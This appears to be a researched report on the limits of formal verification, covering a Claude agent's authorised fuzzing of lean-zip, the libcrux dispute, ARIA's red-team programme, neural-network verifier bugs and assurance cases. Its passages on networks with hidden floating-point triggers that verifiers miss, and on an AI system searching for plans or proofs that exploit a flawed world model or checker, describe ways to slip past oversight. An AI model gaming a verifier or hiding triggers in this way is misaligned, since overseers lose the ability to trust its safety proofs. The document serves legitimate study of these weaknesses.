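In April 2026, Gopinathan gave another Claude agent a copy of lean-zip and had it look for vulnerabilities (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Gopinathan first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, in case the agent gave up early after reading that the code was verified. Gopinathan also removed an optional link to the original C library so that the agent would test only the Lean version.

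The agent started 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and archive extraction. It also ran memory checkers and static analysis tools, and it wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. Gopinathan traced the problems to two faults.

The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2^64 − 1. If n has that maximum value, then

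24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore allocates 23 bytes, too few even for the header, then reads up to n bytes from the file into that space. Whatever doesn't fit overwrites other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

An attacker could trigger it with a 156-byte ZIP file. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains, and lean-zip's archive reader passed that number to the runtime without checking it.

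The other fault was that lean-zip did not check the archive's stated size. If that size is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the sum does not overflow, but the program requests more memory than the machine has and crashes. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the real size of the archive. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked both attacks, although the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs.

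The developers fixed the runtime within days and released the correction on 14 April in Lean 4.29.1 and 4.28.1. The read function now reports an out-of-memory error, and new checks turn similar overflows during allocation into crashes. An attacker can still use a crash to stop a program, but a crash is much less dangerous than overwritten memory.

### What the clean result supports

Neither fault contradicts the theorem. The archive reader had no theorems even in the original version, and the theorem covers Lean functions, not the C++ code that allocates memory for them. A programmer can fairly say that the proven code had no known bugs, but a user who opens the 156-byte file runs the whole program and has little reason to care which part failed.

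Gopinathan found no memory errors or undefined behaviour in the application code, and compares this with Csmith's results for CompCert. The comparison is only partly right, because CompCert's theorem rules out the errors that Csmith looked for, while lean-zip's round-trip theorem is not about memory errors. Lean's type system prevents most of those, whether or not anything is proved about the program. The clean result is therefore good evidence for Lean's compiler and the parts of the runtime that the fuzzers exercised, but weak evidence that the output is right, because the reported checks look for crashes and memory errors. The agent could have tested the output by decompressing files made by the original zlib and comparing the results.

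De Moura argues that writing a proof forces people to make every assumption explicit. This is true of assumptions about the program's mathematics, since a false one will usually block the proof, but lean-zip shows that it isn't true of assumptions about the runtime. The proof succeeded without anyone having to state that memory allocation works, although allocation sometimes didn't work.

Removing the theorems also had a drawback. With them, the agent would have seen at once that the archive reader was unproven, and a tester who wanted to attack assumptions would have started there. Testers could run campaigns both with and without the theorems, since an agent without them might try things that they appear to rule out.

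Claude wrote lean-zip and also ran the campaign against it, so the same misreading of the compression standard could have affected both. The fuzzers generate inputs mechanically, which gives some protection, but Claude chose what to fuzz and wrote the malicious files.

### The first reports about libcrux

A public dispute in 2026 concerned libcrux, a Rust library of cryptographic functions, and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. The company Cryspen develops both, and its developers have verified parts of libcrux. The critic, Nadim Kobeissi, works for Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software and so is in the same industry as Cryspen. Cryspen also has a commercial interest in its libraries' reputation. Outsiders can check most of the technical claims because they are about public source code.

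Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, first published his findings on 5 February and had revised the paper 16 times by late June. It now lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification. He places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs that Cryspen presented as verified. (His texts mostly call the company "CE Labs".)

One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was an integer overflow in hpke-rs, like the one in the Lean runtime. hpke-rs uses a 32-bit counter to give each message a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returns to 0 and the nonces repeat. An attacker can then forge messages under one common cipher and recover message contents under another.

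A third vulnerability was a missing check on public keys. The standard requires software to reject a key exchange whose result is all zeros. Without that check, an attacker could send a specially chosen public key to force this result, making the session keys predictable.

A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, published a reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He says that verified libraries do have bugs, usually in the unverified code around the proven parts, and acknowledges two recent ones in libcrux. One was in fallback code he wrote for a processor instruction, and the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran that code. The other was in an unverified wrapper. He adds that Cryspen has begun revising its documentation and its policy on vulnerability reports.

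Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. His reply does not mention hpke-rs, although its repeated nonces and missing key check were among the most serious findings. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* objects to this omission. It also claims that Cryspen closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes, accused him of bad faith, and merged the same fixes under its chief executive's name four days later, but this is only one side's account.

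### Specifications that contradict the code

Symbolic Software then looked for bugs in the part that Cryspen called verified and reported three. They concern ML-KEM, a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to work out.

ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 into a few bits and later restores them approximately. To restore a d-bit number y, it divides 3,329 × y by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and dropping the remainder:

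restored value = (3,329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

The libcrux specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). Adding 1,664 is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, so the author probably copied it from there. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the correct answer is 0.

The specification is wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. For d = 11, they differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both give 0 for y = 0.

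Another bug was in the specification of encryption, and here too the Rust code was correct. ML-KEM switches polynomials between two representations because multiplication is faster in one of them. The specification added a polynomial in one representation to polynomials in the other without converting it first, which is like adding feet to metres.

The remaining bug was a false lemma (an intermediate statement in a proof) that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. Kobeissi's paper adds a fourth case, in which a wrong specification of multiplication undermines proofs about the ML-DSA signature scheme.

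According to Symbolic Software, these errors survived because no computer had checked the proofs. Cryspen's build files listed the relevant modules as "admitted", which tells the verifier F* to accept them without checking them. By default, the build skipped the module containing the false lemma because it was slow to verify, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned the check on. A status page nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness, while a comment in the source file gave its status as "lax".

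This conflicts with Bhargavan's reply that all the code must be re-verified before Cryspen accepts any change. If the build skips a module, a successful run is no evidence about that module. Reading the build files can settle whether any module is skipped.

Symbolic Software also argues that completed proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against a wrong definition. This is mistaken for the two specification errors, because the code computes something different from the specification and no sound proof could have shown that they match. The developers would have seen the proof fail and looked for the reason. IronFleet's missing guarantee was harder to find because its proof succeeded.

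These three bugs do not disprove Bhargavan's statement about verified code if "verified code" means Rust code with a proof that F* has checked, since in two cases the running code was correct and the third bug was in a proof. But customers would probably take the term to mean everything that Cryspen's status page listed as verified, and in that sense the statement was false. Bhargavan wrote his reply before Symbolic Software published the three bugs, so it is not an answer to them.

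### Gaps in the translation from Rust

In April, Kobeissi examined Hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust into F*. F* verifies the translated code, so a proof applies to the Rust program only if the translation has the same meaning. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes five small cryptographic programs that he wrote to show where the translation can change a program's meaning. Each one compiles and passes functional tests, and Hax translates it without a warning. The programs are demonstrations, not bugs found in libcrux.

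Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports what happened when the firm ran F* on all five translations with full checking:

| Program | Gap in the translation | Result in F* |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | F* can prove nothing about a "while" loop | Failed |
| ML-KEM sampling | Same gap, with an early exit from the loop | Failed |
| ML-KEM arithmetic | The model leaves out silent overflow | Passed |
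| Ed25519 key preparation | A false assumption makes everything provable | Passed |
| ChaCha20 encryption | The model does not define bit rotation | Passed |

F* did not accept either of the two loop programs, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limitation of the solver. The risk is that a team that cannot verify such a module will mark it as admitted, which Symbolic Software says is common practice.

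If an addition overflows in the arithmetic program, a debug build stops, but a release build wraps the result around and continues. Hax models the debug behaviour, so F* can prove that no overflow occurs if every caller respects the function's stated conditions. If an unverified caller breaks those conditions in a release build, the program continues with a wrong number. The counter in hpke-rs also wrapped around only in release builds, so running tests on the release build would be an easy precaution.

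The Ed25519 program contains a deliberate bug. It sets a bit of the secret key that it should clear, and the next line tells F* to assume the bit is clear. This contradiction makes every later claim in the function verify. Symbolic Software writes that only a test of the altered number itself would catch the bug. But it also says the bug produces a different signing key, so a test that compares the public key with a published example should also catch it. Bhargavan says Cryspen runs standard tests of this kind automatically.

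The ChaCha20 program is correct, but F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 bits from one by 15, so it would also verify a version with the wrong rotation amounts. A simple test against published values would expose that mistake immediately.

Symbolic Software says Hax does verify code that uses bounded loops and ordinary arithmetic. When the firm gave Hax functions that broke their stated guarantees, F* rejected them. The firm suggests several repairs, including a one-line fix for "while" loops, which it sent to the Hax developers before publication. It also recommends defining the rotations, offering a model of release builds, and testing each assumption for contradictions before adding it to a proof. To close other gaps, Hax would have to translate a later, more explicit form of the Rust program.

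### Publishing the boundary of a proof

Despite the quarrel, both sides recommend that developers document which modules they have verified, for which properties, and what the proofs assume. Both also want the proofs to run automatically when the code changes. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but reported that the projects differed considerably in how well they documented and checked the boundary of their proofs.

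Bhargavan puts more weight on testing and reviewing the unverified code, including the compiler and the verification tools, and he advises users to ask the developers before relying on a young library. That advice is sensible for a company choosing a library, but most Signal users will never contact Cryspen. They and others who depend on the library indirectly can learn which parts are unverified only if the developers publish that information.

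His figures for HACL*, the older library on which libcrux partly relies, show how knowing which code is unverified can help testers decide where to start. The project generates about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source and adds about 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years of use, the team twice found bugs in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified lines, for instance in code for machines that the team had not tested.

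The libcrux case suggests that developers should not maintain such a list by hand. The status page, the comment in the source file and the build settings each showed a different status for one module. A build script could instead produce the list, marking every module the verifier skipped and every statement it accepted without proof. Developers could then test the list by running Fonseca and colleagues' proposed sanity check on every module marked as verified.

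A useful boundary also specifies which form of the program the proof applies to. In its call, ARIA requires applicants to state whether their claim is about source code, an intermediate form or machine code, and to list the trusted base and remaining assumptions. ARIA also requires them to publish all specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect the claims.

### ARIA's blue teams and red team

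ARIA's £20 million funding call, published on 20 May 2026, makes attacking the assumptions a regular part of building a verified system. Three to six "blue teams", each receiving about £2.5 to £3.5 million, will use AI to build security software and prove its main security properties. A single red team, receiving £2 to £3 million, will attack what they build. No organisation can serve in both roles.

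The work runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, blue teams build and verify a component against a specification and threat model they have declared. The red team can watch this work throughout and then has one week to attack. In the last week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose their next target with ARIA.

ARIA gives three reasons for adding a red team to a proof: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. The red team must therefore test the whole assurance case around each component. Applicants have to explain how they would look for gaps in specifications, false assumptions, and failures in integration and deployment. ARIA does not want ordinary penetration testers who have no real engagement with formal methods.

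The scope is therefore wider than ARIA's claim for proof. ARIA argues that defenders can gain the advantage in "pure cyber", which leaves out social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. A red team that examines deployment may well find misconfiguration, though no proof in the programme is likely to rule it out.

One of ARIA's six example targets is a verified front end for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers. The attacker can send any bytes to the server. The proof should show that malformed input cannot corrupt memory and that nobody gets a session without valid authentication. It assumes the cryptographic functions and the operating system are correct. The outline sets no limit on memory use, so a message with an enormous stated length, like the one that crashed lean-zip, would be a good early test.

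Another example target is a proof checker that can withstand crafted proofs from an AI system. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's checker let an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture pass, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

ARIA sets no numerical score for attacks. The red team has to report what it tried, what happened, and how to reproduce any successful break. ARIA judges a blue team on nine criteria, including performance under attack, the completeness of the specification, the realism of the threat model and the clarity of the proof's boundary. It pays the red team for delivering its work in each cycle, whether or not the team finds a break.

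This avoids rewarding trivial findings, but it doesn't define what counts as a break. Suppose lean-zip had been a blue team's component and the red team had produced the 156-byte file. The blue team could answer that the runtime was on its list of trusted parts and that the theorem never covered archives. Both statements would be true, but the file would still overwrite the program's memory. The reports would be more useful if they recorded whether each attack exploited the proven code, a declared assumption or an unlisted one. The last kind reveals the most about the assurance case because it shows that the list of assumptions is incomplete.

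The design's main weakness is how little time the red team has to attack. It must attack three to five components in the same week, while DARPA's attackers had six weeks with one helicopter. Six weeks of viewing access should partly make up for this. After the attack, the blue teams move on to a new target, and ARIA's schedule does not include a second attack on the repaired component, though later targets may build on earlier ones. With four blue teams at £3 million each and a red team at £2.5 million, ARIA would spend roughly £1 on attack for every £5 on building and proof.

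The rule that keeps the teams independent applies to organisations, not to AI models. ARIA expects both sides to rely heavily on AI, and they could end up using the same model. The red team would then be more likely to miss whatever the blue teams missed, as could have happened with Claude and lean-zip. ARIA could reduce this risk by asking the red team to use at least one model that the blue teams did not.

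ARIA planned to choose the first teams by 31 July and start work on 1 September, which would put the first week of attacks in mid-October. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA promises to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months" and gives no results. A second round for blue teams opened on 4 September, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

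## Proofs about AI systems and tests of their assumptions, 2017 to 2026

lean-zip and libcrux are conventional programs, although an AI system wrote one of them. An AI safety case also has to deal with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that come from training and not from a programmer. Proof can reach only some parts of such a system.

### What people can prove today

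No proof covers the overall behaviour of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier models behave. One obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Another is the models' size, since verifiers already run out of time on some small image classifiers.

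*The Singapore Consensus* lists three things around a model that formal verification could cover: code that AI writes, the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools, and containment measures. A proof about containment has the advantage that it doesn't have to describe the model. For example, seL4's isolation theorem would apply to an AI agent in a partition as it did to the helicopter's camera software, but again it would not cover what passes over permitted channels.

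Researchers can also prove narrow properties of small networks. They have used automated solvers for this since at least 2017.

### Verifying a tiny network

Suppose a network takes one sensor reading x, between 0 and 2, and has two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x − 1)

h2 = max(0, 1 − x)

output = h1 + h2

The team wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Testing x = 0, 0.5 and 2 gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 1, but doesn't check any of the readings in between.

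A verifier can instead compute bounds for the whole range at once. If x is between 0 and 2, then x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h1 is between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so the output is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which no single reading can cause. The verifier therefore splits the range at 1. Below 1, h1 is 0, and above 1, h2 is 0. The other neuron is at most 1 in each half, so the output is at most 1 across the whole range, which proves the claim.

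The best current verifiers also calculate bounds and then split the problem into cases, but their bounds are tighter because they track how neurons depend on one another. In a large network, the number of cases can double with each neuron that needs splitting.

For an image classifier, the usual property is robustness. Take an image x that the network labels correctly, and a small number ε. The claim is

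for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the correct class still gets the highest score

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a seven-layer network that labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved that 66% of the images would keep their correct label if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. On a wider version of the same network, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds for 14% of the images. Each proof covers only tiny changes to one image, so it does not apply to a photograph of the same object from another angle.

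One of the competition's benchmarks uses small classifiers that could screen messages before a larger language model sees them. Its designers reworded each example sentence in many ways, partly with a language model, and converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those lists, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns sentences into numbers, so a new rewording that lands outside the box has no guarantee. A tester could check how well the box covers new rewordings by writing more of them and counting how many fall outside.

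### Verifiers that accept false claims

Neural-network verifiers can have soundness bugs, like the general-purpose provers that researchers have fuzzed. Developers used to look for these bugs mainly by comparing verifiers. If one verifier reported a property as proved and another found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, the first result was wrong. This method doesn't work when no tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every case in one benchmark, and no other tool could refute the result, which later turned out to be unsound.

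Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted range and trained the network to mislabel it by a very small margin. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the range, because many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, and an easily found counterexample would end the test there. Finally, they attacked each network much harder than in training and discarded any planted point if the attacks found a counterexample in its range.

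Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, on 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and found that three had certified false properties. The 2023 version of Marabou did so in 29 cases. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an outside solver, but the cause remains unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were each wrong in ten cases because of a bug in a library they both use to calculate bounds. The library was written as if the window in a certain type of layer always moves across the image in steps as wide as the window itself, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the steps were a different size. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

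A team that had checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT would have gained nothing in these cases, although different groups develop the two tools.

A verifier that returns no verdict cannot make a false claim, so an error-free result on this benchmark also needs careful interpretation. PyRAT made no false claims, but on one type of network it proved only 12.5% of the ordinary cases, compared with 32.5% for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in their better modes. Its error-free record is therefore partly a sign that it is conservative or weak rather than sound.

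In 2025, the competition used a version of this benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team itself had proposed, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In 2026, eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases and gave one such answer. NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developer describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it.

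These counts can miss false proofs, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One benchmark, which encodes 100 random logic puzzles as networks, has known answers, but the organisers are still only considering using such answers for scoring. In the longer term, they aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. That would catch the faulty library's mistakes, as long as the checker did not use the same library.

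### When the running network differs from the verified one

The proof about the tiny network treated its numbers as exact. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can affect a proof through both the verifier's calculations and the network that people later run.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed how to find inputs that prove two verifiers wrong about the running network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that this attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions. They also describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues, who built a network that causes rounding errors inside the verifier's solver. When Szász and colleagues tried that network on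 eight verifier set-ups, three gave wrong results.

Their own attacks are harder to defend against, because they work even if the verifier makes no numerical mistake. To see how, add a term to the tiny network:

output = h1 + h2 + 5 × (1 − s), where s = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the new term is zero and the proof still holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Then s becomes 0, and the output can reach 6. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly prove a bound of 1 for a network that exceeds that bound on every run.

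The order of additions can have the same effect. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216. In that order, no rounding occurs and the answer is 512. If the machine starts with 16,777,216 and then adds the ones, rounding discards each 1 as it is added, and the answer is 0. GPUs, the processors that run most large networks, split long sums among many parallel threads, so the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

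Szász and colleagues hid detectors like these in a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. When a detector fires, accuracy falls to 0.11%. Two of the five resulting networks respond to precision and three to the order of additions. They ran those three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested verifiers in ten set-ups on all five networks.

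| Network | Environments in which the detector fired (of 8) | Set-ups that noticed the danger (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Order 3 | 0 | 0 |

No set-up detected the precision attack either. In one result for Order 1, the network was almost always wrong when it processed one image at a time but worked normally with batches of ten, on the same GPU and with the same library. This is a particular problem for anyone who tests a network before release.

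Order 3 never misbehaved in practice, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can easily list every order that a complex environment might use. They also prove that following the actual order of operations gives correct bounds if that order never changes, so a team that can fix its hardware, software and batch size could use this approach. The usual file formats do not help. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that a format such as ONNX does not record enough detail about how a machine will carry out the calculation.

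Another objection is that all these networks contain deliberate traps. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates L, the most that the winning class's lead over another class can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image if

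lead > L × ε

L is usually an overestimate, and for ordinary networks the spare margin this leaves mostly absorbs any rounding. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. A search of the certified test images found none at the sizes people normally test, between 0.141 and 0.3.

Murray then changed the weights to add 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in floating point. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. The same change produced 204 false certificates on clothing images and 370 on colour photographs. All three counts are minimums, because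 the search could miss counterexamples.

So rounding is a minor concern for a developer who trained the network and runs it at normal precision, but a serious one for a customer who received the weights from someone else. It becomes a bigger concern for the developer at low precision. With 16-bit numbers, Murray's unaltered networks had false certificates for changes of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers.

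To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the permitted range, and requires the lead to exceed L × ε by at least that amount. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. Murray proved the method in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq), but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The main proof also assumes that the machine rounds in the standard way. Some systems replace extremely small numbers with zero, and Murray has only a pen-and-paper argument for those.

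### The world model in guaranteed safe AI

Robustness is a property of a network's output, but people mostly care about what happens when somebody acts on that output. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, if the world behaves as the model predicts. For an electricity grid, the proof might show that

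P(blackout, given the AI's plan and the world model) ≤ 0.000001

One benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition has nine control tasks, in each of which two to six numbers describe the system's state. The benchmark combines the laws of motion, the controller and the safety condition into a single network. The verifier has to prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays in a safe state. The proof does not apply to a real machine that has more friction than those laws of motion assume.

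The world model is an environment model, like the disk model for CapybaraKV, but it is much harder to test. Testers can cut the power to a disk thousands of times, but they cannot black out a country to check the model's predictions. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a million decisions, they would need about three million representative decisions without a failure. People and markets, unlike a disk, may also change their behaviour in response to an AI system's decisions.

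An AI system that searches a large number of plans for one that the verifier will accept may settle on a plan that looks safe only because the world model is wrong. A search for proofs can find a flaw in a proof checker in the same way. Testing the world model on typical past data would give only weak evidence about such plans, because they may lead to situations that have never occurred.

Sceptics can therefore argue that the proof moves the difficulty into the world model without reducing it. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. It also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a control system generally needs to be at least as complex as what it controls. The world model for an AI system that talks to millions of people would have to include those people.

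The best reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. ARIA, which funds work on this approach, wants its modelling language to express ranges of probabilities where nobody knows the true value (ARIA's revised programme thesis calls this Knightian uncertainty). An engineer unsure how much wind power will be available can have the proof cover every plausible amount. ARIA also proposes comparing observations with the model while the system runs, and intends to build tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Critics can at least challenge the assumptions stated in an explicit model, whereas an argument from tests alone may leave its assumptions about the world unstated.

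This reply is convincing for systems such as grid controllers, where engineers know the main physical quantities and can switch to a simpler controller if the observations look wrong. But with wider ranges, the verifier will reject more plans that would have been safe, and wider ranges help only with quantities that somebody thought to include. Monitoring comes too late if one action can do irreversible harm, such as releasing a dangerous organism.

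ARIA has become less ambitious about where to apply the idea. In 2024, it originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In May 2026, it said that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. It now focuses on tools for verification and on applications, starting with cybersecurity. A cybersecurity proof can use a much smaller world model, though ARIA did not say that world models had proved unworkable.

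### Keystone and the assumptions of an inference server

Keystone, a project funded under ARIA's cybersecurity call, aims to verify an inference server, the software that runs a language model for its users. The project is a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Donaldson, one of its leaders, argues that such servers are now critical infrastructure, because many people depend on them and one GPU may process requests from several customers at once. A fault could stop the service or reveal one customer's data to another.

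An inference server has an unusually clear specification, because a transformer language model calculates its next token (a word or part of a word) as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The team wants to prove that a fast server still calculates this function when it uses three optimisations. Paged attention divides the model's working memory into blocks and tracks which request each block belongs to. Prefix caching reuses earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. Continuous batching adds new requests to a group that is already running. All three share memory or processing time between requests, so a bookkeeping error could mix up two customers' data.

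The proof would not show that the model's answers are safe, because a server that faithfully runs a model with a backdoor satisfies the specification.

Keystone began only recently, and its trusted base will depend on how much the team manages to verify. Its proof would have to assume that the following parts work, unless the project verifies them too.

| Part | What the proof would assume | What could make it false |
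|---|---|---|
| GPU | Its arithmetic and memory protection match the formal model | A design fault or a defective chip |
| Driver and firmware | They keep customers' memory separate and clear it before reuse | A bug that leaves old data readable |
| GPU compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | A faulty optimisation |
| Numerical precision | Rounding stays within the limits in the proof | A new library version, number format or order of additions |
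| Model file | Its stated sizes and positions are consistent | A damaged or malicious file |

Testers already have reason to doubt several of these assumptions. Donaldson spent years fuzzing GPU compilers and found many bugs that their developers later fixed. In their conference talk *AI Security at Scale*, Keys and Yuen describe how numbers in a model file become memory addresses and loop limits in widely used inference software. Each number may be valid by itself but unsafe in combination with the others. The archive size that crashed lean-zip was a similar unchecked number.

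The specification is a mathematical function that uses exact numbers, so no floating-point server can match it exactly. The team could instead prove that the server's scores stay within some distance of the exact ones. But if the scores of the two most likely tokens differ by 0.001 and the proof allows an error of 0.002 in each, the server might choose either token, and everything it writes afterwards could differ. Murray's method would not directly provide a limit on the error, because it covers only simple networks whose activation functions need no rounding.

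Alternatively, the specification could fix the number format and the order of every addition. The server would then have to keep to that order while continuous batching changes the batch size, the kind of change that switched Szász and colleagues' Order 1 network between working and failing. *TAO* (2025) notes that systems which remove such variation are considerably slower and harder to engineer. It proposes instead to check each operation's result against a tolerance based partly on theoretical rounding limits and partly on measured errors. An operator could then monitor the precision assumption in service, although errors within the tolerance would still pass.

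The specification also does not cover timing. Prefix caching makes a reply faster when someone has recently sent the same opening text, so a customer who measures response times might learn what others have asked. To rule this out, the team would have to add a leakage model for the server and the GPU or stop customers from sharing a cache.

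## Dividing assurance effort among the assumptions in an AI safety case

Keystone's proof would depend on a GPU, its driver, a compiler, a rounding limit and a model file, and few teams could test all five thoroughly. Any team whose AI safety case includes a proof has to decide which assumption to work on next. Existing methods for building safety cases help teams write down their doubts and, less reliably, rank them.

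### Assurance 2.0 and a seven-day shutdown

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, to an argument that releasing an AI system would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Users of the method first build a positive case, in which every step is logically valid once its side-claims are included. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they list the remaining doubts and decide whether these are small enough to accept.

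One claim in the example, whose details are hypothetical, is that the company needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The evidence for the shutdown step is a successful drill, with a side-claim that the drill resembles a real emergency. The defeater is evidence that managers under pressure to keep the system online have not followed the shutdown procedure.

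In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim above it. A team must therefore deal with all its defeaters eventually, but the order affects how soon it discovers a serious problem. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that attack the logic of the argument, followed by those that could force the largest redesign. They rank the others by a score:

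score = (w1 × probability + w2 × impact) / (w3 × effort)

The probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and the impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the main claim. The team chooses the weights. With all weights set to 1, a doubt about detecting attacks within a day scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about the shutdown drill scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The team would therefore investigate detection first.

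The score adds the probability to the impact, so a defeater that is almost certainly right but makes no difference to the main claim can still rank first. Multiplying the two numbers would avoid this.

Barrett and colleagues do not trust the absolute numbers either. For the seven-day claim, multiplying their illustrative probabilities gives a confidence of about 0.2, while adding up the doubts gives a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such figures only for comparisons, for example to see where more work would help most. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 interviewed practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

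To make the probabilities less arbitrary, Barrett and colleagues put each question to 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, showed them a summary of the answers, and asked again for up to five rounds. The copies gave seven of eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of being right. The estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the process ten times, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of questions, though performance on questions about public events is weak evidence of how well a model can judge one company's software.

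### Separating ignorance from bad news

A single probability does not show whether an assessor has seen no evidence or a lot of conflicting evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use three numbers for each claim, which add up to 1. If r pieces of evidence support the claim and s count against it, then

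belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An assumption that nobody has tested has an uncertainty of 1. If 49 tests support another assumption and 49 count against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and the uncertainty is only 0.02. An assessor with no initial leaning would give both assumptions a probability of 0.5, even though the first needs testing and the second needs repair.

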